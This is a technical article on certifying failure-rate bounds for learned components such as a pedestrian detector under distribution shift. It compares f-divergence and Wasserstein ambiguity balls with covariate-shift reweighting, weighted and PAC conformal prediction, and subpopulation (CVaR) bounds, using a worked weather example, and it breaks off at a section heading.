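# Structured distribution shift models compared with generic ambiguity balls

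## What is an ambiguity ball, and why are its guarantees loose?

A learned component is a part of an engineered system whose behaviour comes from training on examples, such as a camera-based detector that finds pedestrians for a car's braking system. Engineers cannot inspect it line by line as they do ordinary control code, so most of the evidence for its safety is statistical. They run it on test data, count the errors and derive an upper limit on how often it fails. That limit applies to the conditions that produced the test data, but the component is then used in another city or season, where conditions differ. Statisticians call this change distribution shift.

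Two families of methods extend a guarantee across such a shift. An ambiguity ball contains every distribution within a chosen distance of the test distribution, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them. A structured shift model contains only distributions that differ from the test distribution in a specified way, such as the mix of weather, and holds everything else fixed. The ball needs fewer assumptions, but its bounds are often too loose to use. The structured model gives tighter bounds, but they may fail if something it holds fixed changes.

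Throughout, X is the input, here a camera image, and Y is the outcome, the true answer for that image. The source distribution P is the distribution of the test data, and the target distribution Q is the distribution of the data the component encounters in use. The failure rate is the probability that the component's output is wrong in a way relevant to the safety argument, such as missing a pedestrian.

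### Why a measured failure rate needs a shift model

Test results can fail to carry over to new data even when people try hard to keep conditions the same. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) cites CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard image-recognition benchmarks for which other researchers built new test sets using the original procedure. Published accuracies fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by more than 11% on ImageNet, or 50 to 100% more errors. Cauchois and colleagues then ran a more controlled test on nine regression data sets. They built prediction intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time, and reweighted the held-out data towards one end of the direction in which the inputs vary most. Even mild reweighting frequently pushed coverage below 95%, sometimes far below.

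Source data cannot rule this out without some further assumption. If the target may be any distribution at all, it may put all its weight on a single image that the detector gets wrong, and the failure rate is then 100% whatever the tests found. Cai, Jiang and Li (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization*, make the same point about optimisation: when the target may differ arbitrarily from the source, the training data teach nothing about it. A guarantee therefore needs a shift model, a set 𝒬 of target distributions that it is meant to cover. The quantity to bound is the worst-case failure rate over that set,

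sup { Q(failure) : Q in 𝒬 },

where sup, the supremum, is the least upper bound. A certified bound is an upper bound on this number, with a stated confidence. If the real target lies in 𝒬, its failure rate cannot exceed the worst case. The gap between the certified bound and the rate that actually occurs is the conservatism of the guarantee, and a larger 𝒬 can only widen it.

### Distances between distributions

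Distributionally robust optimisation is the study of decisions under a set of candidate distributions. According to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), most people trace it to Scarf's 1958 work on a newsvendor who must order stock before knowing the demand. Scarf used only the mean and variance of demand. Much of the later literature instead uses balls, each defined by a centre (the source P), a distance and a radius.

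Many of the usual distances rest on the density ratio w, which is how many times more likely an input or outcome is under Q than under P. When the two distributions agree, w equals 1 everywhere. An f-divergence averages a penalty for departures from 1:

D(Q‖P) = E_P[f(w)], with f convex and f(1) = 0.

Here E_P is the average under the source, and the function f determines the distance. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (Ai and Ren, 2024) lists three common choices. The penalty f(t) = ½|t − 1| gives the total variation distance, f(t) = t ln t gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence. (Some authors multiply the chi-squared penalty by ½, which halves every radius but leaves the balls themselves unchanged.) Total variation is also the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event. The review *Distributionally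 Robust Optimization* (2019) uses this definition, which needs no density ratio.

KL and chi-squared balls of any radius exclude every distribution that puts probability where the source has none, as *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) notes. For example, if the test data contain no fog, no such ball around them covers a foggy target.

The Wasserstein distance avoids this because it is based on moving probability instead of reweighting it. Given a distance between inputs, such as two images, it is the smallest average distance that the probability mass of P must move to turn P into Q. A Wasserstein ball can therefore contain distributions with inputs that never occurred in testing.

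### A detector in three kinds of weather

In an invented example, a detector works in three recorded operating conditions, or contexts: clear day, dusk and fog. The share of each context changes between testing and use, but the failure rate within each context stays the same.

| Context | Source share | Target share | Density ratio | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 70% | 50% | 0.714 | 1% |
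| Dusk | 20% | 30% | 1.5 | 3% |
| Fog | 10% | 20% | 2 | 12% |

The source failure rate is 0.7 × 1% + 0.2 × 3% + 0.1 × 12% = 2.5%. In the target it is 0.5 × 1% + 0.3 × 3% + 0.2 × 12% = 3.8%. Nothing happens within a context, so the density ratio depends on the context alone, and the distance between source and target follows from the table:

- Total variation: ½ (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.2.
- KL: 0.5 ln 0.714 + 0.3 ln 1.5 + 0.2 ln 2 = −0.168 + 0.122 + 0.139 = 0.092.
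- Chi-squared: 0.7 × 0.286² + 0.2 × 0.5² + 0.1 × 1² = 0.057 + 0.050 + 0.100 = 0.207.

These are the smallest radii at which each ball contains the target. In practice nobody would know them, and a careful engineer would choose a larger radius, so this comparison makes the balls' guarantees look tighter than they would be.

### With a yes/no failure, only the average counts

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove the first theorem of *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* with a short derivation that shows the main reason the guarantees are loose. The supremum is usually pictured as an adversary who reweights the source data to raise the failure rate but must stay inside the ball.

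Let r be the failure rate under P, and take any reweighting that the ball permits. Replace the weights on the failing cases by their average, and do the same for the weights on all the other cases. The failure rate under the new weights is what it was before, because it depends only on the total weight of the failing cases. Since f is convex, averaging cannot increase the penalty E_P[f(w)], so the new weights are still inside the ball. The adversary thus loses nothing by using only two weights. If q is the failure rate that results, failing cases get the weight q/r and the others get (1 − q)/(1 − r). The worst case over a ball of radius ρ is the largest q, up to 1, that satisfies

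r f(q/r) + (1 − r) f((1 − q)/(1 − r)) ≤ ρ.

This formula depends on the detector only through its source failure rate r, so the result is the same however the failures are spread over images, contexts or classes.

For total variation the left-hand side reduces to |q − r|, so the bound is r + ρ = 2.5% + 20% = 22.5%. For chi-squared it reduces to (q − r)²/(r(1 − r)), which gives

q = r + √(ρ r(1 − r)) = 0.025 + √(0.207 × 0.025 × 0.975) = 0.025 + 0.071 = 9.6%.

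The KL bound has no closed form, but bisection gives q = 0.1164, or 11.6%. As a check, substituting q into the divergence gives 0.1164 ln(0.1164/0.025) + 0.8836 ln(0.8836/0.975) = 0.179 − 0.087 = 0.092.

The true target rate is 3.8%, so the tightest of these bounds is about 2.5 times the true rate and the loosest is nearly six times. All of them assume that r is known exactly. With finite test data, we replace r with an upper confidence limit, which is safe because the worst case rises with r. If that limit is 3%, the chi-squared bound rises from 9.6% to 10.8%.

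None of these bounds is slack as a statement about its ball. A distribution exists in the chi-squared ball under which the detector really does fail 9.6% of the time, and working it out explains where the excess comes from. The adversary gives every failing image the weight 0.096/0.025 = 3.84 and every other image the weight 0.904/0.975 = 0.927, with this result:

| Context | Source share | Worst-case share | Source failure rate | Worst-case failure rate |
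|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 70% | 66.9% | 1% | 4.0% |
| Dusk | 20% | 20.3% | 3% | 11.4% |
| Fog | 10% | 12.8% | 12% | 36.1% |

The detector becomes three to four times worse in every kind of weather, including on clear days, while the weather itself hardly changes. An engineer who worries about a foggier city ends up guarding against a different event, in which the images within each context become much harder in exactly the way that makes this detector fail.

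Hu and colleagues conclude that, for yes/no errors, the worst case over an f-divergence ball ranks classifiers exactly as the ordinary average does, so long as the worst case stays below 100%. Suppose a second detector fails on 2.5% of images in each of the three contexts. Changing the weather mix cannot raise its error rate, yet every ball assigns it the same bound as the first detector. An engineer who wants to know which detector is more robust to shift therefore learns nothing from the ball beyond what the average already showed.

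Cauchois and colleagues use the same reduction for prediction sets, which are sets of candidate answers. Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true answer, so a miss is again a yes/no event. They note that summarising each pair (X, Y) by a single score cannot increase an f-divergence, so a ball on the pairs maps into a ball of the same radius on the scores. They show that guaranteeing coverage over the whole ball amounts to running the ordinary method at a stricter level, which depends on f, the radius and the desired coverage but not on the data. With the chi-squared radius of the example, guaranteeing 95% coverage throughout the ball requires sets that cover 99.2% of the source. In optimisation, *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) reports that, for KL balls, limiting the probability of violating a constraint over the whole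 ball is equivalent to setting a stricter limit under the central distribution alone.

Both bounds become looser relative to the true failure rate as components improve, which is a drawback for safety arguments because they usually concern rare failures. For small r, the chi-squared bound exceeds r by roughly √(ρr), which shrinks much more slowly than r does. If an improved detector fails a tenth as often in every context, the source rate falls to 0.25% and the true target rate to 0.38%, but the chi-squared bound falls only to 2.5% and the total variation bound stays above 20%.

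### Wasserstein balls and nearby failures

A Wasserstein ball escapes the derivation above, because its adversary has to move images and cannot simply reweight them. How far the images are from failure now matters. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016) gives a formula for the worst-case probability of a failure set over a ball of radius ε, namely the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of

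λε + E_P[max(0, 1 − λ c(X))],

where c(X) is the distance from the input X to the nearest failing input. (Assume here that the image itself determines whether the detector fails on it.)

Suppose that every input which does not already fail has a failing input at distance d, and none closer. A share r of the inputs has c(X) = 0 and the rest have c(X) = d, so the expression becomes λε + r + (1 − r) max(0, 1 − λd). As λ grows from 0 to 1/d this changes at the constant rate ε − (1 − r)d, and beyond 1/d it rises. When ε is below (1 − r)d the minimum therefore sits at λ = 1/d, and the worst case is

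r + ε/d.

For larger ε, the minimum is at λ = 0 and the worst case is 100%. Moving one unit of probability to failure uses d of the radius, so a radius of ε allows ε/d of additional failures. A radius of one tenth of d raises the detector's worst-case failure rate from 2.5% to 12.5%.

Whether that is tolerable depends on how d compares with the size of the real shift. In the example, turning the source into the target means moving a fifth of the probability from clear day to dusk or fog. If images from different contexts are at least a distance D apart, the ball needs a radius of at least 0.2D to contain the target, and the bound is then at least 2.5% + 20% × D/d. If D equals d, this is 22.5%, the same as for the total variation ball. Once D is about five times d, the bound reaches 100% and the guarantee is useless. This is likely with pixel-based distances, because fog alters a whole image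 while a small, well-chosen perturbation can often cause an image classifier to fail. A distance that puts failures far away and realistic weather close would help, but building one requires assumptions about which changes are plausible.

### The case for the ball, and the trouble with its radius

Researchers who use balls know that they are conservative. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) say in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* that their formulation is more conservative than most methods that adapt to a given target, because it lets inputs and outcomes shift jointly. But it needs no data from the target and no record of which subpopulation a case belongs to. Cauchois and colleagues do not assume a structured shift, partly because methods for a change in the inputs need the density ratio, which is hard to estimate for high-dimensional inputs such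 as images. They also cite the view that a change confined to the inputs is in practice no more plausible than a more general one, especially when unobserved factors influence the outcome.

The second objection is serious. If a new camera lens or a new style of winter coat makes pedestrians harder to detect in every context, the failure rates in the table are wrong, and so is any bound that relies on them. But a ball only helps there if its radius is large enough, and we can't learn how large that is from source data. Duchi and Namkoong leave open how to choose f and the radius, and offer heuristics. Cauchois and colleagues look for sizeable regions of the input space where the existing predictions do badly, and choose a radius large enough to maintain coverage in those regions. They describe the method as well motivated but still heuristic. It also restricts the inputs to a region while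 keeping the distribution of Y given X fixed, so they are using a structured model to set the radius of a generic ball.

### Restricting what may change

Hu and colleagues attribute the pessimism to the adversary's ability to weight each case separately, which lets it put more weight on the failing ones. They instead sort the data into recorded categories and let the adversary reweight only whole categories, so the distribution of images and outcomes within each category stays fixed.

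Restricting the shift to the shares of the three contexts removes most of the excess. Within a total variation ball of radius 0.2 on those shares, the worst shift moves 20 points of share from clear day, where the failure rate is 1%, to fog, where it is 12%. The bound is therefore 2.5% + 0.2 × (12% − 1%) = 4.7%. For the chi-squared ball, Hu and colleagues give a formula that holds as long as the radius is not too large: the average failure rate plus √ρ times the standard deviation of the failure rates across categories. Here that standard deviation is 3.3 percentage points and √ρ is 0.455, so the bound is 2.5% + 1.5% = 4.0%. The unrestricted chi-squared bound has the same form but uses the standard deviation of individual failures, √(0.025 × 0.975), or 15.6 points. Almost all of that variation lies within the contexts, so changing only their shares cannot exploit it.

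| Ball | Radius | Bound, ball on all distributions | Bound, ball on context shares only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.207 | 9.6% | 4.0% |
| KL | 0.092 | 11.6% | 4.1% |
| Total variation | 0.2 | 22.5% | 4.7% |

(The KL figure in the last column comes from a numerical search over context shares.) The true rate is 3.8%. The choice of distance now matters little, although it mattered a great deal for the unrestricted balls. If the engineer also knows the target shares, the weighted average gives the true rate directly, without a ball.

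Restricting the ball also affects how well training works. Hu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on eight data sets with three objectives: the ordinary average loss, the worst-case loss over a KL ball, and the worst-case loss over a KL ball on the class frequencies alone. They scored each classifier by its worst error rate when the class frequencies change. On the letter data set, this worst-case error rate was 36.6% with ordinary training, 34.7% with the generic ball and 22.5% with the restricted ball. However, the restricted ball raised the ordinary error rate from 14.3% to 19.3%. On satimage, a data set of satellite images, its worst-case error rate was no better than that of ordinary training (39.6% against 39.5%).

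Recorded categories are one way to restrict the adversary. Two others start from the fact that a joint distribution factors in two ways, which Cai and colleagues use to define the standard kinds of shift:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y).

The left side is the distribution of images times the distribution of the true answer for a given image. The right side is the frequency of each answer times the distribution of images that go with it. A shift may change only one factor in a product. Ai and Ren point out that unlabelled images from the target are enough to estimate a change in P(X), but a change in P(Y|X) can't be detected without true answers. They argue that a single ball around the joint distribution, which doesn't distinguish between the factors, can be overly conservative in practice.

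Four structured models cover most of the literature. Covariate shift lets P(X) change and holds P(Y|X) fixed. For example, foggy images become more common, but any given image keeps the same distribution of true answers. Label shift lets the class frequencies P(Y) change and holds P(X|Y) fixed, so pedestrians may become more frequent while images of pedestrians look the same as before. In subpopulation shift, the target is a part of the source population that makes up at least a fraction α of it. The population stays fixed and only the selection from it varies, so the worst case is an average over the worst fraction α of cases, known as conditional value-at-risk. A parametric shift family lets a few physical parameters vary, such as fog density or sun angle, and holds everything else about the scene fixed, including how those parameters alter the image.

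## What can be guaranteed when only the distribution of inputs changes?

Under covariate shift, the labelled source data still show how the detector performs on each kind of image, and only the proportions of each kind differ in the target. An engineer who knows the target proportions, or can estimate them from unlabelled target images, can reweight the test results and bound the failure rate for the target.

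### The reweighting identity

Write p and q for the densities of P and Q. The density ratio of a pair (x, y) is

q(x) q(y|x) / (p(x) p(y|x)).

Covariate shift makes q(y|x) equal to p(y|x), so the ratio reduces to w(x) = q(x)/p(x). Averaging any quantity h(X, Y) under the target then amounts to averaging w(X) h(X, Y) under the source:

E_Q[h(X, Y)] = E_P[w(X) h(X, Y)].

Statisticians call this importance weighting. Let Z be 1 when the detector fails and 0 otherwise. The target failure rate is E_P[w(X) Z], and the average of w(X_i) Z_i over n labelled source samples is an unbiased estimate of it.

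In the running example, X is the recorded context. A typical set of 4,000 labelled samples contains 28 failures on clear days, 24 at dusk and 48 in fog. Weighting these by 0.714, 1.5 and 2 gives 152 failures, or 3.8%, which is the true target rate.

Like the KL and chi-squared balls, the identity cannot cover a target with inputs that the source lacks.

### How much sampling error the weights add

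If w never exceeds a bound B, each term w(X_i) Z_i lies between 0 and B. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its mean, then gives a certified bound. With confidence 1 − δ, the target failure rate is at most the weighted average plus

B √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

For 4,000 samples, B = 2 and 95% confidence, the margin is 2 × √(2.996/8000), or 3.9 percentage points, and the certified bound is 7.7%. This is below the chi-squared ball's 9.6%, even though that figure includes no allowance for sampling error.

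Without a bound on w, a rare kind of image could carry an enormous weight and still be missing from the source sample, so no number of samples would limit the error in this way. (If the engineer knows B but nothing else about w, the target rate can be as high as B times the source rate, here 5%.)

Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful here because it allows for terms spread evenly between 0 and 2, while nearly all of them are 0. The actual variance of w(X) Z is 0.0636, and the usual normal approximation gives a margin of 1.645 × √(0.0636/4000), or about 0.7 points. That figure is only approximate for a finite sample. The empirical Bernstein inequality of Maurer and Pontil is a true guarantee that uses the variance s² measured in the sample:

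s √(2 ln(2/δ) / n) + 7B ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

In the example this comes to 1.1 + 0.4 = 1.5 points, and B affects only the smaller term.

The effective sample size, n / E_P[w²], is a common measure of how much precision reweighting loses. Since w averages 1 under the source, E_P[w²] equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence between target and source. In the example that is 1.207, so 4,000 source samples give about as much precision as 3,314 target samples. The formula is a good approximation when failures are unrelated to the weights. But fog has both the largest weight and the highest failure rate, so the variance above corresponds to only about 2,300 target samples.

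### Weighted conformal prediction

So far we have taken the detector's failure rate as given. With prediction sets, the engineer chooses the miss rate, but a lower rate requires larger sets. Conformal prediction is a standard way to build such sets without assumptions about the model, and *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extends it to a changed input distribution.

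The ordinary split version fits a model on one part of the data and uses another part, the calibration data, to set a threshold. Each calibration case gets a score V_i that is high when the prediction is far from the truth, such as |Y_i − prediction|. For a permitted miss rate β, the threshold is the 1 − β quantile of the n calibration scores together with one infinite score, which stands in for the new case. The prediction set contains every answer whose score is at most the threshold. This works because the score of a new case from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks.

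Under covariate shift the ranks are no longer equally likely. Suppose the n + 1 cases arrive shuffled, and we ask which one came from the target. The density of an arrangement in which it is case i is q(x_i) times the product of p(x_j) over the other cases, times conditional factors that are the same in every arrangement. Dividing by the product of all the p(x_j) leaves w(x_i), so case i is the target case with probability proportional to its density ratio. The procedure follows directly:

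1. Compute the scores V_1, …, V_n on the calibration data.
2. For a new input x, give calibration case i the weight w(X_i) / (Σ w(X_j) + w(x)), and give the infinite score the weight w(x) / (Σ w(X_j) + w(x)).
3. Take the smallest threshold t such that the scores up to t carry a total weight of at least 1 − β.
4. Include every answer whose score is at most t.

The sets contain the true answer with probability at least 1 − β in the target, for any model and score. Any constant factor in w cancels, so the engineer needs the ratio only up to scale. If the new input alone has more than a fraction β of the total weight, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every possible answer. In the running example with 95% coverage, this happens for foggy images when there are fewer than about 38 calibration cases.

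Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, using linear regression and a desired coverage of 90%. They created the shift by resampling the test data with weights that depend exponentially on two of the five inputs. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal prediction averaged 90.2% coverage without the shift and 82.2% with it. Using the true weights restored coverage to 90.8%. With those weights, coverage varied more between splits than it had without the shift, and about as much as it did for an unweighted method limited to the effective sample size.

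### A guarantee for the calibration data in hand

The 1 − β coverage guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. Even without a shift, coverage falls below 1 − β for about half of those draws (Pournaderi, 2026, *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*). A safety argument concerns one deployed system, so it needs a guarantee that holds with high confidence over the draw of calibration data.

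Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, obtain a guarantee by rejection sampling. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) For each calibration case from the source, they draw a random number between 0 and 1 and keep the case if the number is at most w(X_i)/B. The kept cases, n/B on average, are independent draws from the target. The number of misses among them is binomial, so the exact Clopper–Pearson upper limit applies. Park and colleagues choose the smallest prediction sets for which that limit stays below β. The result holds with probability at least 1 − δ over both the calibration data and the random numbers.

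The same steps bound the failure rate of a fixed detector. In the running example, the engineer keeps all 400 foggy images, 600 of the 800 dusk images and 1,000 of the 2,800 clear-day images, which matches the target proportions. The detector fails on about 76 of these 2,000 images, so the exact 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 4.6%.

| Method (4,000 labelled samples, 95% confidence) | Margin | Bound on the target failure rate |
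|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, B = 2 | 3.9 points | 7.7% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 1.5 points | 5.3% |
| Rejection sampling with Clopper–Pearson | 0.8 points | 4.6% |
| Normal approximation (not exact) | 0.7 points | 4.5% |

With B = 2, discarding half the data gives the tightest exact bound because a binomial limit is much sharper than a general inequality for weighted sums, which more than makes up for the lost samples. The drawbacks are that engineers with the same data get different answers, because the selection is random, and that a large B leaves few cases to count.

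### When the largest ratio is misleading

Pournaderi's running example has a large B but only a small shift. A subgroup makes up 0.05% of the source and about 1% of the target, and the populations are otherwise the same. The density ratio is about 21 in the subgroup and 0.99 elsewhere. With 4,000 samples, the Hoeffding margin would be 41 points, and rejection sampling would keep about 190 of them. Yet the chi-squared divergence is 0.2, about the same as in the weather example.

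Pournaderi proves that B is not the relevant scale for the weighted threshold. Suppose the threshold misses more than β + γ of the target. It then lies below a fixed score s, the target's 1 − β − γ quantile, and the calibration scores below s carry at least 1 − β of the weight. Equivalently, the sum of the independent terms

w(X_i) (1{V_i < s} − (1 − β))

is at least zero, although each term has a mean of −γ or less. A single concentration inequality limits the probability of that event. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin as before, B √(ln(1/δ)/2n), while Bernstein's replaces the range by the variance. The variance depends mainly on how large w is among the missed cases. At worst, these are the fraction β of the target with the largest ratios, so the price depends on the average of w over that fraction, its conditional value-at-risk. For β = 5% this average is 5.2 in the subgroup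 example, a quarter of B.

This refinement doesn't help in the weather example, because fog makes up 20% of the target, so the worst 5% has a ratio of 2 throughout. Using the variance still helps. Pournaderi's formula gives a margin of 1.2 points for 95% coverage, so the engineer would set the weighted threshold at 96.2%. In his approximate comparison at 95% confidence, the weighted threshold does better than rejection sampling when the tail average is below about 0.45B, which is true of the rare subgroup but not the weather example.

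Pournaderi shows that for any threshold rule there are score distributions on which the miss rate differs from β by an amount on the order of √((1 + χ²) β(1 − β)/n), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. B also appears in the smaller terms of his bound, and the engineer must know a valid value for it, which the largest ratio in a sample does not provide.

### Estimating the ratio

Usually w is unknown, and the standard way to estimate it is to train a classifier to tell unlabelled source and target inputs apart. If the classifier gives input x a probability c(x) of coming from the target, the odds c(x)/(1 − c(x)) are proportional to w(x) by Bayes' rule. Tibshirani and colleagues reached 91.0% coverage on the aerofoil data this way, with both logistic regression and random forests.

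The odds are unstable where source data are scarce, because c(x) is close to 1 there and an increase from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the weight from 99 to 999. Even with only five inputs, far fewer than the millions in a camera image, the random forest sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, and hence an infinite weight. Tibshirani and colleagues had to cap its probabilities at 0.99.

Labelling more data also does not reduce errors in the ratio. If the engineer estimates the target shares as 55%, 30% and 15% instead of 50%, 30% and 20%, the weighted failure rate approaches 3.25% instead of 3.8% as people label more images. Pournaderi notes that only the part of the error related to the scores matters, but no procedure can detect that part from the source data and the estimated ratio alone.

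Park and colleagues therefore put an interval around each weight. They sort inputs into ten bins by the classifier's output, count the source and target inputs in each bin, and derive upper and lower limits for the ratio, assuming that the densities vary little within a bin. They then use the worst-case weights, which are easy to find because they are the upper limit for every example that the prediction set misses and the lower limit for every example that it covers.

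They tested this on DomainNet, a collection of images from 345 classes in six styles, with all styles as the source and one as the target. They used 50,000 calibration images and set the limit on the miss rate at 10%. Unweighted sets missed 14.2% of sketches and 36.3% of infographics. Weighted conformal prediction with the classifier's raw weights missed 11.6% of sketches and 11.4% of infographics. The interval method missed at most 7.8% for every target, but its sets were large, averaging 40 classes for sketches and 216 for infographics. The underlying classifier was wrong on 71% of infographics. A cruder method that uses only the bound on the ratio needed 142 classes for sketches and all 345 for infographics.

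### Limiting the weights, or doing without them

Work from 2025 and 2026 tries to prevent extreme weights, mostly by accepting a small known error. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, cap the ratio at a chosen level B while fitting it. For any candidate function g, the reweighting identity gives

E_P[(g − w)²] = E_P[g²] − 2 E_Q[g] + a constant,

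so unlabelled samples from both distributions are enough to find the g closest to w. Wang and Goel search only among functions that never exceed B. Capping removes some of the target's weight, namely 1 − E_P[min(w, B)], which they estimate from the average of the fitted weights. They then raise the desired coverage by that amount. The number of samples they need grows with B, but not with the size of the true ratio. On synthetic data and on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from camera traps, they report tighter and more stable coverage than ordinary weighting gives.

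Whether capping is worthwhile depends on how much of the target has a large ratio. In Pournaderi's example, capping at 1 loses about one point of coverage and reduces the range from 21 to about 1. In the weather example, capping at 1.5 loses 0.1 × (2 − 1.5), or five points, which is all the miscoverage a 95% guarantee allows.

*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) uses kernel mean matching instead of estimating the density ratio. This method chooses weights between 0 and B to match the averages of many smooth functions on the weighted source and the target. The paper bounds the coverage error by a term for the remaining mismatch plus a term proportional to 1/√(effective sample size). The bound explains why extreme weights hurt, but it is too loose to certify anything, because the second term alone is about 11 percentage points with an effective sample size of 3,314 and 95% confidence.

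They also let the optimisation abstain on target inputs that the source does not support, as long as it keeps a minimum fraction of them all. The coverage statement then applies only to the inputs it keeps. On molecular property prediction benchmarks, they report a coverage gap more than 50% smaller than that of existing methods. A vehicle would need a safe fallback for when its detector abstains.

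Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, avoid estimating the full ratio by letting the threshold h(x) vary with the input. They fit h by quantile regression on the source scores. At the best fit, a small change to h in the direction of w cannot reduce the loss, which implies

E_P[w(X) (1{V ≤ h(X)} − (1 − β))] = 0.

By the reweighting identity, this means that the target coverage is exactly 1 − β. For the condition to hold, the fit must be free to move in the direction of w, so Joshi and colleagues add a penalty that pulls a multiple of h towards w. Computing the penalty requires only the two averages in the squared-error formula above. They prove that coverage is correct to within a small error term, and report better results than existing methods on crime data and RxRx1, a set of microscope images.

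### Choosing what counts as the input

All of these methods take X as given, but in a safety argument the engineer chooses it. If X is the raw image, the assumption that only the input distribution changes is easy to accept, because the image largely determines whether it shows a pedestrian. But the ratio w is then close to useless. Images from a new city or camera differ from the source images in so many details that a good classifier can identify nearly all of them as new, and w is enormous or undefined.

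If X is the recorded context, w lies between 0.7 and 2, and the engineer can estimate it by counting. Tibshirani and colleagues describe one case where this is valid, in which a low-dimensional variable influences the high-dimensional input and only that variable's distribution changes. The distribution of images within each context then cancels from the ratio. But the assumption is now much stronger, because the failure rate in fog must be the same in both cities.

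The ratio for a context is the source average of the image ratios within it. Averaging can only reduce E_P[w²], so a coarser X never lowers the effective sample size. What it can do is hide a shift. Suppose the 10% of fog in the source consists of 8% light fog, where the detector fails 7.5% of the time, and 2% dense fog, where it fails 30% of the time. Together they give the 12% in the original table. If the target has 10% of each, the engineer gets different answers depending on whether the records separate them:

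| | Fog as one context | Light and dense fog separate |
|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 2 | 5 |
| Effective sample size (of 4,000) | 3,314 | 2,793 |
| Weighted failure rate | 3.8% | 5.2% |
| Normal margin | 0.7 points | 1.1 points |
| Hoeffding margin | 3.9 points | 9.7 points |

The true rate is 5.2%, so the normal-approximation bound of 4.5% from the coarse records is wrong. The finer records give the right rate with a wider margin, which depends heavily on the 80 labelled images of dense fog. Splitting further by camera or season would make the assumption even more believable, but eventually some contexts would have no labelled images.

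Recording contexts also helps when the target mix is unknown. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) gives a method whose coverage holds for every reweighting in a chosen class, whereas earlier methods handled a single shift. If that class contains all reweightings of the recorded contexts, coverage holds for any mix of weather, and the method needs no target data.

A learned representation is a middle case between raw images and contexts. For ImageNet photographs with synthetic corruptions such as noise or blur, Park and colleagues trained the network to produce similar features for source and target images, which creates the overlap that raw pixels lack. Their prediction sets then missed the true class for 6.1% of images and contained an average of 36 of the 1,000 classes. But overlap in the features does not ensure that only their distribution changes. If training maps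 a foggy street with a pedestrian and a clear street without one to similar features, the correct answer for those features differs between source and target, and the weights cannot correct for it. Park and colleagues had labelled target images with which to check their error rates, but an engineer who depends on this method usually does not.

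## How badly can a component do on a subpopulation of a given size?

Reweighting needs the density ratio, or unlabelled target data to estimate it from. An engineer may have neither when approving a component, because nobody yet knows which city it will go to. A weaker assumption is that the target will resemble some part of the test data that isn't too small. The guarantee then has to cover whichever such part the component does worst on.

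A component can stay within a risk limit on average but exceed it on a small subpopulation. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) describes a system for intensive-care alarms with a certified limit on the risk of unsafely suppressing an alarm. With the limit at 5%, the risk was 2.9% (180 of 6,133) for cases with complete waveform data and 7.5% (16 of 213) for cases with no usable pulse waveform, which made up 6% of evaluations. The overall risk stayed within the limit in every run. The same alarms recur across runs, so the counts overstate the amount of evidence, but the group without the pulse waveform did worse in every run.

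### Subpopulations and density ratios

A distribution Q is a subpopulation of size at least α if the source is a mixture that contains it:

P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′, for some a ≥ α and some distribution Q′.

All the foggy images form a subpopulation in this sense, and so does a random half of the dusk images.

*Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) shows that a distribution Q is a component of P with weight at least α exactly when the density ratio of Q to P never exceeds 1/α. If P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′ with a ≥ α, then aQ is nowhere larger than P, so the ratio is at most 1/a, which is at most 1/α. Conversely, if the ratio is at most 1/α, then P − αQ is nowhere negative, and dividing it by 1 − α gives a distribution that can serve as Q′.

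The target in the running example has a largest ratio of 2, so it is a subpopulation of size 0.5. This is why rejection sampling could turn source data into target data by discarding half the cases.

This set is also an ambiguity ball. Duchi and Namkoong point out that it contains every distribution within ln(1/α) of the source in the Rényi divergence of infinite order, which is the logarithm of the largest density ratio. A limit on size alone is therefore a generic model. It becomes structured when the engineer also restricts which variables can determine membership in the subpopulation.

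### The worst case as a tail average

Let L be the loss on a case, which for the detector is 1 on a failure and 0 otherwise. The adversary chooses weights w between 0 and 1/α that average 1 under the source. For any such weights and any number η,

E_P[wL] = η + E_P[w(L − η)] ≤ η + (1/α) E_P[max(0, L − η)].

The equality holds because w averages 1. The inequality holds because w is at most 1/α, and because cases with a loss below η only lower the left-hand side. Every η thus gives an upper bound. The smallest bound comes from setting η at the 1 − α quantile of the loss, and the adversary can reach it by giving weight 1/α to the cases above η, no weight to those below, and whatever makes the average 1 to those exactly at η. The worst case is therefore

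CVaR_α(L) = min over η of { η + (1/α) E_P[max(0, L − η)] },

which is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) of the loss, its average over the worst fraction α of cases.

For a yes/no failure with source rate r, the worst fraction α of cases contains as many failures as will fit, so the CVaR is r/α, or 100% if r exceeds α. With r = 2.5% and α = 0.2, it is 12.5%. As with f-divergence balls, the result depends on the detector only through r.

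### Subpopulations defined by recorded variables

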